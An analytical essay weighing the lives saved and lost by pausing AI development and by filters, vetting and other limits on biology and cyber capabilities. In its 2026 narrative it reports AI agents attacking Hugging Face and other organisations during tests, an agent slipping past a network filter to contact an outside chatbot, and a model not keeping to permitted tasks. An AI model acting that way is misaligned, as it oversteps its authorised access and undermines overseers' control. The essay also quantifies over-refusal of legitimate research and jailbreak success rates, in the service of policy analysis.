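Suppose a pause cuts the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points if developers obey it. If they evade it, the risk rises by 1 point, because less careful people carry on the work in secret. Either way, the delay costs as many lives as 0.3 points of risk. With *p* as the chance of compliance, the pause saves lives overall if:

2p − 1(1 − p) − 0.3 > 0

p > 1.3 ÷ 3 ≈ 43%

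With a 60% chance of compliance, the pause is worth 0.5 percentage points, or 40 million lives in a population of 8 billion. With a 30% chance, it loses the equivalent of 32 million lives.

The required chance of compliance depends on how evasion would affect the risk. If evading the pause left the risk unchanged, a 15% chance of compliance would be enough. If obeying the pause cut the risk by only 1 point, and evading it still added a point, the chance would have to exceed 65%. Supporters of a pause therefore need evidence about evasion as well as about safety research.

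### What companies and governments did in 2026

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate pause.

OpenAI had already found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face that month. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which models learn by earning rewards) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced narrower measures. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused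 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that slowing AI's progress could give safety research and testing another year or two, and that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a pause would save more lives, but he gave no figure that a regulator could use. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

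OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* gives governments a larger role, saying that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Giving governments that role would partly answer the objection about consent, but it would let companies continue at their present speed until governments decided.

OpenAI soon stopped work again, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its permitted tasks in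 internal tests.

Governments did less to slow development. On 25 September the United States announced an ongoing dialogue with China and a channel between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, Gizmodo reported.

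The August pause probably caused few deaths. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Even if the two-week pause delayed every benefit of AI, and AI could already prevent one in a thousand deaths, the delay would have caused about 2,400 deaths.

The benefits are harder to judge because outsiders cannot tell how much the pause reduced the chance of catastrophe, if at all. OpenAI had time to strengthen its controls, but another agent got past them within a month of the restart. The company noticed and stopped the run, which is some evidence that its monitoring worked. Not all other developers waited, since Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

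## Narrow limits on biological and cyber capabilities

The limits that AI companies now use most block only some of a model's answers, mainly on biology and hacking, while a pause holds back the whole model. People should lose much less of a model's benefit under these limits than under a pause, but the limits also protect against fewer dangers.

### What the developers restrict

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, which, according to Fortune (2026), includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to widen access later through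 Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. According to its help pages, OpenAI now invites individuals, companies and governments to apply.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In model summaries updated on 2 October, Anthropic (2026) treats its leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Expert testers found that it struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users without expertise failed to notice.

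When a model reaches CB-1, automated filters block requests for help with weapons. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic also restricts dual-use biology, meaning research that could do harm as well as good. It released the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with only the weapons filters.

These decisions rest partly on judgment. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, so it assumes the strongest ones do. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2, and pointed out that the finding relied on labor-intensive evaluations.

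### What beginners can do with a language model

Refusing to help with biology saves lives only if the help would have made an epidemic more likely. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, criticises an early study for not comparing language models with an ordinary internet search before claiming that the models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. RAND researchers made that comparison with 45 participants, who planned attacks on paper. Plans made with a language model did not score significantly higher than those made with internet search alone.

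*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory whether language models help novices do biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

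People with language models did get further through most of the tasks, and finished one, growing human cells, about six days sooner. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimate that a language model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

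The trial is good evidence that language models had not made this work easy for beginners by mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also received a working laboratory and materials, and did the tasks separately, so the trial cannot show whether any of them could have completed a whole project alone.

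The trial is even weaker evidence about later models or trained users. Its newest models came out in August 2025, near its end, and a biologist can spot a wrong answer that a beginner would follow. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could bring people with limited training to expert level or above on tasks done entirely at a computer. Only another laboratory trial can settle whether better models will also make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

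### How many deaths the limits might prevent

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts on the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

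The study's abstract gives the figures 0.3%, 1.5% and then 0.4%, the last being the risk with safeguards. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% suggests that safeguards would prevent 1,100 expected deaths a year. But the 0.4% belongs to a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts put the risk in that scenario at 1.25% without safeguards, so the correct sum is:

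(1.25% − 0.4%) × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year

This is a minimum for that scenario, because the smallest epidemic the experts were asked about would kill 100,000 people. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people, the safeguards would prevent about 21,000 expected deaths a year.

The scenario may overstate what AI can do. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a group of experts and superforecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning the results of the laboratory trial. The forecasters had expected 27% of people with language models to complete the core tasks. They said they would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with language models and 5% without.

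Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a different method and gets larger estimates. He considers only lone attackers and very small groups, and estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, he expects deaths to rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the second figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

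| Estimate | Change in annual risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: safeguards added | 1.25% to 0.4% | At least 850 fewer |
| Parry and colleagues: AI makes beginners five times as successful | 0.3% to 0.7% | About 400 more |
| Righetti: AI coaches lone attackers | 0.15% to 1.0% | 12,000 more |
| Righetti's reviewers: the same | 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 more |

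The figure of 400 assumes that each outbreak kills 100,000 people. The last three rows give the harm that AI might add, which is the most that a perfect limit on AI could prevent. Righetti's figures are higher mainly because he expects a typical epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people.

These figures include little allowance for extinction. If one epidemic in 10,000 killed everyone, the fall of 0.85 percentage points would prevent roughly another 7,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction, but at that rate it would matter more than all the ordinary epidemics in the first row. It is also the only part of the calculation where counting future generations would make a large difference.

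### What the refusals cost

Companies measure how often their models refuse harmless requests, and the rates are low. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an Anthropic model from 2025, reports that the model refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.13% for an earlier model. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 a harder test of 61 permitted security tasks, each run ten times. Haiku 5.5 helped in 98.9% of cases, up from 88.7% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

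Those rates understate how much useful work the limits block. Anthropic ran the Haiku test on the model alone, while customers may also run into separate filters. More importantly, Anthropic counts a refusal as wrongful only if it breaks the company's own rules, so the rates leave out useful work that those rules forbid. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that its model Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, Opus 5. It admits that Fable 5 therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

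Some of the restrictions on harmless questions were avoidable. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filters, which cut the number of harmless biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Forkast. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now get through more often. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* notes that the filters still block some low-risk questions as a safety margin.

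A short delay to medicine could lead to more deaths than those in the table. On the most cautious assumptions used earlier, AI has an even chance of being able to prevent 10% of deaths, so delaying all of its medical benefits by a year would lead to an expected 3.1 million deaths, or about 8,500 for each day of delay. A delay of less than two and a half hours would match the 850 deaths in the first row, and a delay of about a day and a half would match Righetti's 12,000.

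A filter on one model would delay only some of AI's medical benefits. If the refused requests would have contributed 1% of those benefits, and researchers completed the same work a month later by other means, the year's refusals would lead to the loss of about 2,600 lives. That is more than the first estimate in the table but much less than Righetti's.

Access to the weaker model, Opus 5, also makes up for some of the loss. On an Anthropic test of protein design, Opus 5 scored 42.4% and Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0%. A biologist redirected to Opus 5 may lose little on such tasks, although a benchmark is a poor guide to a whole research project. But if the stronger model adds little to a scientist's work, it may also add little to an attacker's, which would weaken the case for restricting it.

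Giving more weight to deaths that a company's model helped to cause would not change much. If each counted 1.5 times as much as a death that it failed to prevent, 850 would become 1,275, still equal to less than four hours' delay. As with a pause, a company's own refusal is easier to defend on grounds of rights than a law that makes every company refuse.

### Why vetting users changes the balance

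A filter usually has no information about who is asking a question, so it has to treat a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker alike. Trusted access adds that information. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, goes mainly to vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a model for life scientists that OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Its main safeguard is vetting users.

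Vetting could preserve most of the benefit because relatively few people do the most useful research. If vetting let four fifths of the refused work in the example go ahead at once, the loss would fall from about 2,600 lives to 520.

Righetti's assumptions suggest that it would also preserve most of the protection. He supposes that AI coaching would raise the share of people able to make a dangerous virus from 20% to 40% among 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and from 1% to 11% among 20 million science and engineering graduates. That adds 30,000 capable biologists and 2 million capable graduates. He thinks a capable biologist is about five times as likely to try as a capable graduate, but the added biologists would still make less than a tenth as many attempts as the added graduates.

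A vetted user can still be dangerous, and an attacker can steal an account. Vetting may also favour large institutions over independent researchers or small laboratories in poor countries, where new treatments already arrive late, and slow approval would delay their work. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass the access on to their customers. The second rule keeps the model from unvetted customers, but it also stops a security company from building the model into a product for hospitals that have no experts of their own.

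### Cybersecurity and the value of a head start

Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of deaths for cyber limits. Deaths from cyberattacks are usually indirect, for instance when an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, and investigators may never connect a particular death with the attack. The harm done when a model refuses a cyber request is just as hard to count, because the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find and repair it. During OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which the company is reporting to the software's maintainers.

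Refusals alone would not stop a determined attacker. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts can expose the attacker, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

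OpenAI expects these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run. Its monitoring may stop legitimate work, sometimes including long tasks unrelated to security. The monitoring also checks for harmful actions by the model itself, which vetting customers cannot prevent. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

The best argument for giving defenders access first is that a repaired flaw stays repaired. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes the company's warning that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare" as these capabilities spread. If defenders used a six-month head start to repair 80 of 100 serious flaws in hospital software, attackers who later got an equally capable model would find only 20 left. The protection would last after the limit stopped working, provided hospitals installed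 the repairs. There are fewer lasting repairs in biology, although governments could use the time to stockpile vaccines and watch for new diseases.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run it without the developer's filters or vetting and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A limit at one company then saves lives only by stopping people who would have used that company's model to cause harm and will not switch to a published one.

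The experts' 0.4% figure was for a scenario in which this problem had been solved. Governments required companies to keep the weights of leading models private, companies added safeguards against attempts to get round the rules, and major economies made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The Belfer Center reports that in the United States, safeguards on leading models are mostly voluntary and DNA screening is not mandatory across the whole private market. No single company can therefore take credit for saving all 850 lives.

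Even without those laws, a company's limit can delay the danger. If an equally capable open model appears nine months later, the limit prevents at most three quarters of a year's expected deaths, or about 640 by the experts' figures. After that it gives little protection, though some may remain because many attackers lack the skill to run an open model well. Biologists, meanwhile, keep losing time for as long as the limit lasts. A company should therefore review each restriction when open models catch up, and relax it if it no longer keeps anything from attackers.

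Two measures depend less on who controls the model. Screening DNA orders works regardless of which model, if any, the buyer has used. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of training, so the model has less dangerous ability for anyone to unlock. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness at cyber offence and biological threats partly to this approach. It would protect an open model better than refusals would, but it would also withhold the missing knowledge from vetted vaccine researchers.
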